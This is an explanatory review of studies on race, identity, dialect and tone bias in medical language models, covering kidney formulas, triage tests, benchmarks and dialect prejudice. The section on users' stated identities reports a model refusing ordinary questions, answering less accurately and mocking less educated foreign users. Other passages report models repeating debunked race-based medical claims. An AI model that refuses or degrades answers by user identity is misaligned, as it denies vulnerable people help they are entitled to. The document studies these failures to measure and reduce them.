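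Critics say the new formula is less accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies with different results. One found similar agreement with measured kidney function after race was removed, with some bias remaining, and the other found more bias and lower accuracy. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old formula led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured function. He warns that the new one would remove a kidney disease diagnosis from a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that, in a large Amsterdam cohort, the new formula identified more kidney disease among people of African descent but did not make diagnosis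 more accurate overall.

Both sides want equal treatment, but they disagree about which patients count as equal. The new formula gives the same estimate to two people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, while Williams wants people with the same true kidney function to get the same estimate. If creatinine differs between groups at the same true function, no formula based only on creatinine, age and sex can meet both standards. A different blood marker, a protein called cystatin C, may avoid the conflict. In the study that found lower accuracy without race, including race made no difference to the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C.

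A formula that leaves out race can still contain assumptions about it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, studied the formulas that define normal lung function. They calculate that the current version, which averages across racial groups, is equivalent to assuming that 62% of the gap between Black and white Americans came from harmful exposures such as pollution. Whether to adjust for race also depends on how the result will be used. Setting a lower norm for Black patients can delay a diagnosis, but in 1978 US regulators required a racial adjustment for cotton workers so that employers wouldn't turn away Black applicants. Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because they judged that the accuracy lost by removing it would be unfair to underserved groups.

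Language models learn from text written before and after these changes. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on nine questions, each asked five times, between May and August 2023. Two physicians checked every response. All four models repeated debunked race-based claims at least once. They all correctly denied that white people have larger brains, but gave false information about differences in skin thickness. Five runs per question are enough to show that the fault exists, but too few to estimate how often users would encounter it.

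The kidney answers also show how a paired test can miss a problem. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race in the calculation whether or not the question mentioned a Black patient, so comparing the two versions of the question might have found no difference. For lung capacity, the models brought up race-based norms only when the question mentioned race.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the race adjustment in three models. They asked each model to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients and fitted the standard formula to its answers. For the same age, sex and creatinine, estimates for Black patients were 15.3% higher from GPT-4, 22.7% higher from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% higher from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude's adjustment was larger than the one in the 2009 formula. Companies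 have since replaced all three models, so these figures don't describe the products people use in December 2026. A test written in 2020 might have marked the 15.3% adjustment as correct, so anyone reusing an old medical benchmark needs to check its answers against current guidelines.

### Consistency and adaptation

Bui and colleagues divide research on medical questions in different languages into two camps. Supporters of consistency argue that diseases and drugs work the same way whatever language a patient speaks, so the advice should be the same. They regard differences as a safety problem, because wrong or incomplete medical information can kill. In one study that supports their view, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness, and rated depression as less severe, in Chinese than in English, which would be hard to defend as respect for Chinese culture.

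Supporters of adaptation argue that good advice has to fit the health service, food, family and money a person has. They also object that the supposedly universal answer is often an American one. In one case, a scoring rubric penalised dietary advice for women in India because the advice did not match a list of fish sold in the US.

Some go further and want models to include traditional medicine. Bui and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators complain that models default to Western treatments, although about 80% of people in Africa rely on herbal medicine for primary care. Such wide use is a good reason for models to know about herbal remedies and their interactions with other drugs, but it doesn't show that the remedies work, and a patient with malaria needs an effective drug in any culture.

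Much of the disagreement goes away if researchers judge the parts of an answer separately. The country doesn't affect how a drug works but does affect when screening starts, and the best explanation depends on the reader. But Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions this way, and no study of whether consistency or adaptation leads to better results for users.

### A survey of 348 professionals

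To find out what experts prefer, Bui and colleagues surveyed 170 people in medicine, 121 in language technology and 57 in anthropology, in Germany, Spain and the US. They recruited through professional networks and the online survey platform Prolific. Respondents chose between two statements. One was that the answer to a question should rest only on current science, whatever language the question is in. The other was that language is part of cultural identity, so the answer should follow the medical practices of that language's culture.

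Medical professionals were divided within and between countries, with 65% choosing consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the US. The difference between Germany and the US was statistically significant. Anthropologists preferred adaptation by at least three to one in every country. Language technologists leaned towards consistency on average, but the lean was not strong enough in any single country to rule out an even split. Some groups were small, with only 21 language technologists in Spain, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

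Bui and colleagues suggest that US medical professionals are more aware of cultural differences. They support this by noting that the US also has the highest share of medical papers on culture, followed by Spain and then Germany. The matching order is weak evidence, because three countries can be ranked in only six ways and two rankings could agree by chance.

The wording of the options probably affected the results. A doctor who wants advice to fit the patient's country, but not to vary with the language of the question, would agree with neither statement and could only pick "other". Of the 44 relevant comments, 13 favoured keeping the medical content the same while changing how it is communicated, and 8 objected that language and culture are different things. The survey also didn't include patients, even though the advice affects them.

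The team then tested whether language models could stand in for the respondents. They gave 11 freely downloadable models a persona, such as a medical professional working in Spain, and asked the same question 20 times for each combination of profession, country and language.

| Profession | People choosing consistency | Models choosing consistency with that persona |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19.2% | 16.2% |
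| Language technology | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 53.7% | 83.6% |

The models simulated anthropologists well but exaggerated support for consistency in the other two professions. They also failed to reproduce the differences between countries. When prompted in English to answer as US medical professionals, they chose consistency in 212 of 220 runs (96%), although real US medical professionals favoured it less than any other medical group. A developer who consulted simulated doctors instead of real ones would have got a false impression of agreement.

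### Testing for difference awareness

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for difference awareness, which is a model's ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to, and only then. They distinguish three types of fairness test. Descriptive tests cover questions of fact, and normative tests cover judgements that depend on values. Correlation tests measure associations, for example by having a model complete a sentence about a woman's job. Wang and colleagues left out correlation tests because these don't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be.

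Their benchmark covers eight scenarios, with 2,000 questions each.

| Type | Scenario | Example where the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which racial group is overrepresented in a job |
| Descriptive | US law | Which religious group a synagogue may favour when hiring a director |
| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group has a better claim of persecution in a country |
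| Normative | Stereotyped assumptions | Whether it is worse to assume that a wheelchair user or another man failed to follow a discussion |
| Normative | Offensive phrases | Whether a joke about poverty is more harmful about Africans or Europeans |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Which racial group needs more effort to increase its numbers in a job |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party |

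In each scenario, half the questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. Many of the 16,000 questions are rewordings of one another. For example, the legal questions that call for a distinction come from 66 situations, each reworded about 15 times.

The benchmark has two scores:

DiffAware = questions where the model correctly distinguishes the groups ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

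CtxtAware = questions where the model correctly distinguishes the groups ÷ (those questions + equal-treatment questions where it wrongly picks a group)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 300 of 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ (600 + 300) = 0.67. A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero on DiffAware. One that got every distinction right but also picked a group in every question that didn't call for one would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

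Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

Some common fixes for bias made the models worse. When the team gave three of the larger models added instructions, such as a request to give an unbiased answer without stereotypes, DiffAware fell in nearly every scenario except asylum. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that there was no difference between women and men. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

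The normative scores are based on the benchmark's values, so someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the "correct" answers wrong. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scenarios. The benchmark also leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so a model with a good score might still get kidney formulas or screening ages wrong.

### Equal treatment as a shortcut

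Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but often fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. They draw on the idea from psychology that people facing a hard question sometimes answer an easier one instead. Their remedy is to have the model decide whether group membership matters in the situation before it answers the question.

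The October 2026 study tested this on ten models, using the four normative scenarios. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and scenario, ahead of direct questions, requests to remove bias, definitions of the two principles and worked examples. GLM-5.1's score on affirmative action rose from 11.8% to 79.1%, and Kimi-K2.6's rose from 29.2% to 80.9%. The results for GPT-5.6-Luna show the cost:

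| Scenario | DiffAware, direct question | DiffAware, two steps | Overall accuracy, direct question | Overall accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped assumptions | 17.2% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1% | 43.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

Overall accuracy, which includes the equal-treatment questions, fell in two of the four scenarios. In the first step, GPT-5.6-Luna classified group membership as relevant in 96.7% of the affirmative-action questions, although it was relevant in only half. Much of the DiffAware gain in that scenario came from distinguishing between groups on almost every question.

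Zhang and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside seven of the models. They identified the units that were most active when a model was told that equal treatment applied, and those most active when it was told that group differences mattered. Switching off 100 equal-treatment units in each layer of a model lowered its score on equal-treatment questions by 20.4 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for random units. The equal-treatment units were fewer and more coordinated than the group-difference units, and in six of the seven models they were usually more active when the researchers asked a question directly. These results are consistent with equal treatment being an easy default rule, but they don't establish that the rule causes the wrong answers.

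In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's first-step decision with either the correct one or the wrong one. GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware score on offensive phrases was 43.9% with the correct decision and 42.7% with the wrong one, compared with 27.1% when the model was asked the question directly. Correctly recognising when groups differ can therefore explain very little of the improvement in that scenario.

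Models can also make too many distinctions without such prompting. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B could identify which benchmark questions required recognising a group difference, without asking it to answer them. It was right on only 11.3% of the equal-treatment questions, mostly because it treated irrelevant differences as relevant. Training on explanations written by a stronger model improved its decisions but made some of its own explanations more harmful. In one example, the trained model correctly decided that a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but its explanation was that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality.

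## When a stated identity changes the answer

A patient's race, income or housing can be a good reason for different advice, but many medical decisions should not depend on them. Many paired tests check whether a model's answers change with a stated identity, meaning a trait named outright in the prompt, such as "the patient is Black". The results range from large effects to no clear effect, because both the models and the tests differ.

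### Building a test with identity labels

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten freely downloadable models on children's emergency cases. They first asked each model to rate the urgency of cases from 352 hospital records, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with no mention of the child's background. Then they added one line, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter or had no health insurance, and asked again. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stayed the same. Their prompt included an instruction to ignore this kind of background.

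The team switched off random sampling and ran each case five times to see whether the models repeated their answers. One small model gave the same urgency level all five times in only 3.7% of cases, so they left it out of the bias analysis. They also checked that a model could respond to medically important facts, because a model that put every child at level 3 would show no reaction to race but would still be useless. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, raised the urgency in 86% of cases when the added line said the child was having a seizure.

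The same model's results for four of the identity labels show why the choice of comparison matters:

| Line added to the case | Became less urgent | Became more urgent | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 points less urgent |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 points less urgent |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.4 points less urgent |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 8.2 points more urgent |

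The White label changed 16% of decisions and the Black label 19%, but their net effects were almost identical. Hospital notes seldom record that a patient is White, and the model may be reacting to an unusual line or simply to extra text. Anyone who compared only the Black label with the unlabelled case would have attributed the effect to race, even though the White label had it too. The two language labels shifted decisions in opposite directions, with a gap of almost 18 points between them. Some extra caution may be reasonable when a nurse can't take a full history, but it is hard to justify treating a child as less urgent because the notes mention English.

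The last step is to allow for the number of comparisons. A study with 33 labels and four medical questions makes 132 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about seven would look significant even if no label had any effect. Several medical studies correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/132, the next with 0.05 × 2/132, and so on. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings that pass should be false alarms. The procedure doesn't help with unnatural labels, because a model that reacts to odd wording will do so however many cases the researchers run.

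### Emergency cases in 32 versions

In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

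AI models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from UCSF CODEX, a group at the University of California, San Francisco. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and survived correction for multiple comparisons. It also reports a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ groups.

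With 1.7 million outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of an effect is more informative than its p-value. Ratios can also mislead, because seven times as many recommendations could mean a rise from 1% of patients to 7%, or from 10% to 70%. The income result is the easiest to call unfair, because a patient's income has no bearing on whether a scan would find anything. The results for the other groups are harder to judge, since they often got more care. An unnecessary invasive procedure is plainly harmful, but an extra mental health assessment does most damage if it replaces the search for a physical cause.

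Some of the same researchers repeated the design for stomach and bowel complaints. In June 2025, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 cases, each in an unlabelled version and 33 labelled ones. They compared the odds of a mental health recommendation, meaning the probability of receiving one divided by the probability of not receiving one. These odds were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for unlabelled patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If a model recommended a mental health assessment for 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would raise this to 29%.

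That is a real difference but far less than sevenfold, although the two studies used different cases and measures. Levartovsky and colleagues pooled the ten models, so the result could come from a small effect in all of them or a large effect in a few. One of OpenAI's models wrote the cases and two gastroenterologists reviewed them, but cases from a single model may be less varied than those of real patients.

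A test of three Chinese models found that identity affected some decisions much more consistently than others. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan 19 cases with every combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each version 25 times. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one trait altered how highly the models ranked the diagnosis that experts thought most likely. These changes favoured no group consistently, except that insured patients got the better ranking in the two cases where insurance affected it. Decisions after the diagnosis differed more consistently between groups. The models were more likely to refer ethnic minority, uninsured and low-income patients to another hospital, and more likely to recommend pain medication for men.

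Demographic labels still change newer models' answers. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three of them on dental X-rays, comparing labelled and unlabelled prompts 7,050 times per model.

| What changed when the prompt had a label | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 7.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
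| Invasiveness of treatment | 8.2% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Urgency | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Pain management | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Model's stated confidence | 45.6% | 9.7% | 5.0% |

No model was the most stable on every decision. Claude changed its diagnosis most often but hardly ever changed the urgency, whereas Gemini changed both equally often. These flip rates don't show that any group got worse care, because they don't include the direction of the changes or the rate expected from chance.

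### A null result with wide intervals

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (February 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues also looked for effects of identity. They built 60 cases from 30 scenarios, presenting each scenario once with symptoms only and once with test results or examination findings as well. They wrote 16 versions of each case, varying the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses in all. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect on the advice.

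This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. The estimated odds ratio for race was 1.96, which would mean Black patients had about twice the odds of under-triage, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 7.53. If the product under-triaged 5% of White patients, that interval would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 3% to 28% for Black patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves told the journal that the result reflects "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity".

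The interval is wide because the 960 responses were not independent. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 16 versions of a case mostly produced the same advice, so repeating them added little information. The clear-cut emergencies in the main test came from two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When a product gets nearly every version of a case wrong, or nearly every version right, the patient's race can make little difference to the results. A better test of the effect of race would need many more emergencies rather than more versions of the same ones.

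Playing down the symptoms did have a significant effect, but only in the 30 borderline cases, where physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable. The share of responses that moved away from the product's original advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Those percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The reported odds ratio is 11.7, with an interval from 3.7 to 36.6. It is probably higher than 4.5 because the statistical model compares versions of the same case with one another.

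A relative's dismissive remark clearly made the chatbot's advice less stable (odds ratio 11.7), but there is little evidence that it made the advice more dangerous. Of the 40 responses that changed, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline cases recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe.

Null results on race are probably under-reported, as negative findings generally are. This one appeared in a paper mainly about missed emergencies, and might have been harder to publish in *Nature Medicine* on its own. (Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no significant racial bias in texts ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for patients with HIV.) Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their plans before they see any results. Young and Matthews did this for their triage study, fixing their measures, thresholds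 and three of their four hypotheses in advance. They changed the fourth after seeing results from two models, and reported the change.

### Larger effects in ambiguous cases

If labels matter most when the right answer is uncertain, a test of clear cases will underestimate their effect. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, a September 2026 experiment, used deliberately ambiguous cases and found much larger differences than most triage studies have. Across ten model set-ups, the models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of White patients, 15.6% of Black patients and 7.4% of Latino patients with the same symptoms. They diagnosed depression in 71% of the Latino patients and 24.8% of the White patients. A Latino patient with anorexia could therefore be treated for the wrong illness.

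The models diagnosed anorexia in 29.8% of male patients and 17.5% of female patients, although the disorder is far more common in women. This result can't be defended on the grounds that doctors also use population frequencies when a case is unclear, as they do with age and breast cancer. The overall harm depends on how many real patients have symptoms this ambiguous, which an experiment with invented cases can't measure.

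### When the model writes the patient

Teachers of medicine can use language models to write practice cases, in which the model sets the patient's identity. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied the identities produced by OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The team wrote ten versions of a request for a patient case, applied them to 18 medical conditions and ran each combination 100 times on each model, which produced 36,000 cases. For each condition, they subtracted each group's share of real US patients from its share of the model's patients.

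Black patients were over-represented by a median of 44 percentage points in o3-mini's cases and 31 points in DeepSeek-R1's. Women were under-represented by 27 and 23 points. At least one racial group's share was wrong by more than 20 points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found errors of this size in 12 of 18 conditions with GPT-4, so the newer models' reasoning does not seem to have helped. (The comparison relies on GPT-4's published results, not on a new run with the same prompts.)

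The models' written reasoning suggests one explanation. In a sample of 20 DeepSeek-R1 cases, the model often chose a patient's race because the disease was "more prevalent in" that group, without using any figures. But a disease can be more common in a group even when most patients don't belong to it. If Black people make up 13% of a population and are twice as likely as everyone else to have a disease, they make up only 23% of the patients. A model that always concluded "the patient is Black" from "more common in Black people" would make every patient Black.

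Docking and colleagues point out that the models may be writing typical cases rather than a representative sample. If 60% of people with a disease are women, a woman is a sensible choice for a single textbook case, but a hundred cases all about women would misrepresent who has the disease. The models did consistently exaggerate the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients. A teacher who needs a varied set could avoid some of this exaggeration by choosing the patients' identities and asking the model to write only the medical details.

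The distortions also depend on the model. In Liu and colleagues' study, men made up 79% of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42% of real patients in China. Qwen gave ethnic minorities about twice their real share of these cases, and Baichuan's cases included no minority patients.

Stereotyped cases harm patients less directly than changed advice does. No patient gets a worse recommendation when the model writes them, but students who have read dozens of cases about Black patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, may later be slow to consider it in anyone else. The cases can therefore harm people they leave out as well as those they stereotype. As with pictures of doctors, the problem appears only across a whole set, so a paired test can't detect it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures stereotyping in medical models separately from whether their answers change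 with a patient's race or sex, and finds that the two are distinct.

Some tests measure a model's assumptions about groups by asking direct questions. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, all else being equal. The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. This answer has a factual basis, because obesity is more common among poorer children. The question also forces a comparison that a parent would rarely ask for, and the result doesn't show that the models would give the two children different advice.

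A model's assumptions about patients can still affect its decisions. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that when a prompt asked models to pay attention to diversity and equity, they sometimes gave a patient a race or social background that the case did not mention. The average rate was 49% for four leading commercial models and 19% for nine models tuned for medicine. Across all 47 models in the study, a small share of these additions changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A test that only varies stated identities would miss this error, because the model adds the identity itself.

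### When the label describes the person asking

A chatbot may also know something about the person typing, who is often the patient. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether this affected the answers of GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They placed short biographies of users before multiple-choice questions. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of school science questions. The biographies described people who were highly educated or had little schooling, and who came from the US or abroad.

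Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither trait had this effect alone, since the rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no similar rise. In an experiment that varied schooling and country but kept the hobbies and style the same, Claude got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography, 94.8% for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4's scores in that experiment did not differ significantly.

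Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude explained nuclear weapons when it was asked, with no user biography, which bombs release much of their energy as heat. When the biography described a Russian villager called Alexei, it refused to discuss the subject and suggested talking about fishing instead.

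Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. Alexei introduces himself in broken English and mentions his river, his old car and his love of folk music, which few people would do before asking a science question. His biography also combines a stated identity with a way of writing, so either could have caused the effect. Some replies read as if Claude had mistaken the biography for a character to play. In one, Claude described its own expertise as car repair and whittling, the hobbies of the fictional Texan in another biography. Such a mistake would still be a failure, but a different one from deciding that the user didn't deserve an answer.

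The results were less consistent with more natural biographies, which the team adapted from those of real doctoral students. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed about equally well for users from the US, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian students, but on TruthfulQA it did better for the Chinese students than with no biography. A user's identity can matter even if they don't introduce themselves to a chatbot, because products with a memory feature store facts about users and bring them into later conversations. These results are for three models from 2024 and can't be applied to the products of December 2026. A repeat of the test on current models could provide the same facts as saved memories, in neutral English, to separate the effect of identity from that of style.

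Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, generated 42,000 pieces of medical advice from Llama 3 8B for 84 user profiles that varied in age, sex and ethnicity. They measured how hard the advice was to read with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Advice for intersex users required 24.6 years of schooling, compared with 22.7 for women and 22.5 for men. Indigenous users also got harder text than White and Asian users, particularly on mental health. But each profile had its own set of 500 questions, so the groups were not compared on identical questions. The absolute scores are a bigger problem than the gaps, because 22 years of schooling is more than most doctors have.

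## When wording, dialect or accent changes the answer

Most people never tell a chatbot their race, schooling or first language, but their writing often gives clues. Two patients with the same symptom might type "I have had numbness in my left arm since Tuesday" and "my left arm been numb since tuesday". If a model gives less accurate advice to the second patient, and one group writes that way more often, that group gets worse service even though no prompt mentions the group.

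As with questions about chronic disease, the accuracy gap between groups depends on how much their messages differ. If a style lowers accuracy by 10 points and appears in 40% of one group's messages and 10% of another's, it produces a gap of 3 points.

### Misreading the text or guessing the writer

A model can fail people who write in a dialect in two ways. It may misread the text. In African American English, "I been had this cough" means that the cough started long ago, and a model that takes it for a recent cough could suggest the wrong tests. Or it may understand the message but answer differently because it infers that the writer is Black, poor or badly educated. More dialect in the training data should help with misreading, but it might not help with the second problem, and could make it worse if the model gets better at inferring the writer's background.

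Both problems have plausible causes in training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Reward models, which predict raters' choices during preference training, were about 4% less accurate on text in the dialect.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* describes an attempt to separate the two mechanisms. Three models gave health, legal and salary advice, and also guessed the user's race from the same prompts. When the prompt was in African American English, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black 9.7% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B did so 14.5% of the time. OLMo2-7B never did, yet its advice differed most between the dialects, by 4% to 8% depending on the task. Wording can therefore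 shift a model's answers without any sign that the model has inferred the user's race. In GPT-5.2's health advice, the guess about race made no detectable difference, but in its salary advice it went with a difference of about $1,200. (What a model guesses when asked directly may not be what affects its other answers.)

Some newer models recognise the grammar of African American English well. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested this on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. Across five grammatical features, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on found an average of 98% of the excerpts that contained the feature, and an average of 85% of its detections were correct. With reasoning off, 57% were correct. These scores don't rule out misreading, because spotting a feature is easier than understanding what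 it means.

### The same symptoms in a different tone

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared how physicians and models respond when a patient's wording changes. They started with 1,954 cases, including posts from a Reddit health forum, cancer cases with a message from the patient, and exam-style cases. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases in up to four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colourful with words such as "really" and "very", or making the patient sound less certain with phrases such as "maybe" or "I think". They left out gender rewrites where gender was medically relevant, and changed the tone only in the forum posts and cancer messages.

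This produced 6,232 scenarios. Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each one: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see someone in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, with three physicians reading each one, giving 7,356 annotations. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer on the original case counted as correct for every version.

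On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. On cases rewritten in a colourful tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and about 5 for physicians. Some of the physicians' drop comes from the scoring. Each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answer on the original cases, but physicians who read a rewritten case had to match other people's votes.

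The tone could also justify different advice, since a patient who says something "really" hurts may be in worse pain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting, where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same |
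|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians' figure was bound to be close to zero, because if the majority answer stays the same, at least two of the three physicians who read the rewritten case must have got it right. The selection doesn't help or handicap the models in this way, so their losses are the meaningful result. These averages cover all four rewrites. For the colourful tone alone, GPT-4o's loss on the selected cases was 5.4 points, about half what it was before the check. MedGemma's small loss is not a reason to prefer it, because always giving the most common answer would have scored at least 84%, well above MedGemma's accuracy.

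Models were also more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewrites often made them more so. When tone worsens a model's advice, the result would therefore typically be an unnecessary visit or test, although some models also missed care that patients needed.

The benchmark has no neutral rewording to compare with the changes of tone. Yang and colleagues showed with medical exam questions that models change many answers after any rewording, so part of the loss may not be due to tone. Gourabathina and colleagues didn't measure which groups of patients write colourfully or hesitantly, so their results can't be used to estimate a gap between groups. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

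*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study from the same group, reached similar conclusions by a less reliable method. It compared four older models with 36 medical students, rather than physicians, on 800 clinical texts. The students' decisions seemed steadier than the models' when the gender or style of a message changed. The study measured steadiness by mutual information, which is how much knowing the decision on the original text helps predict the decision on the rewritten one. But a model that sent every patient for tests would score zero even though its decision never changed. The models in MedPerturb recommended tests or other resources for nearly everyone and home care for almost no one, so their low scores are weak evidence of instability. The 2026 benchmark avoids this problem by measuring accuracy.

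MedPerturb also found that replacing the original case descriptions with GPT-4's summaries of simulated consultations affected people more than models. When the students read the summaries, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms.

### Prejudice against African American English

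African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be walking to school" means that he walks there regularly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether language models are biased against its speakers. The study, later published in *Nature*, adapted a technique from the 1960s in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard English, and asked what the writers were like without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy".

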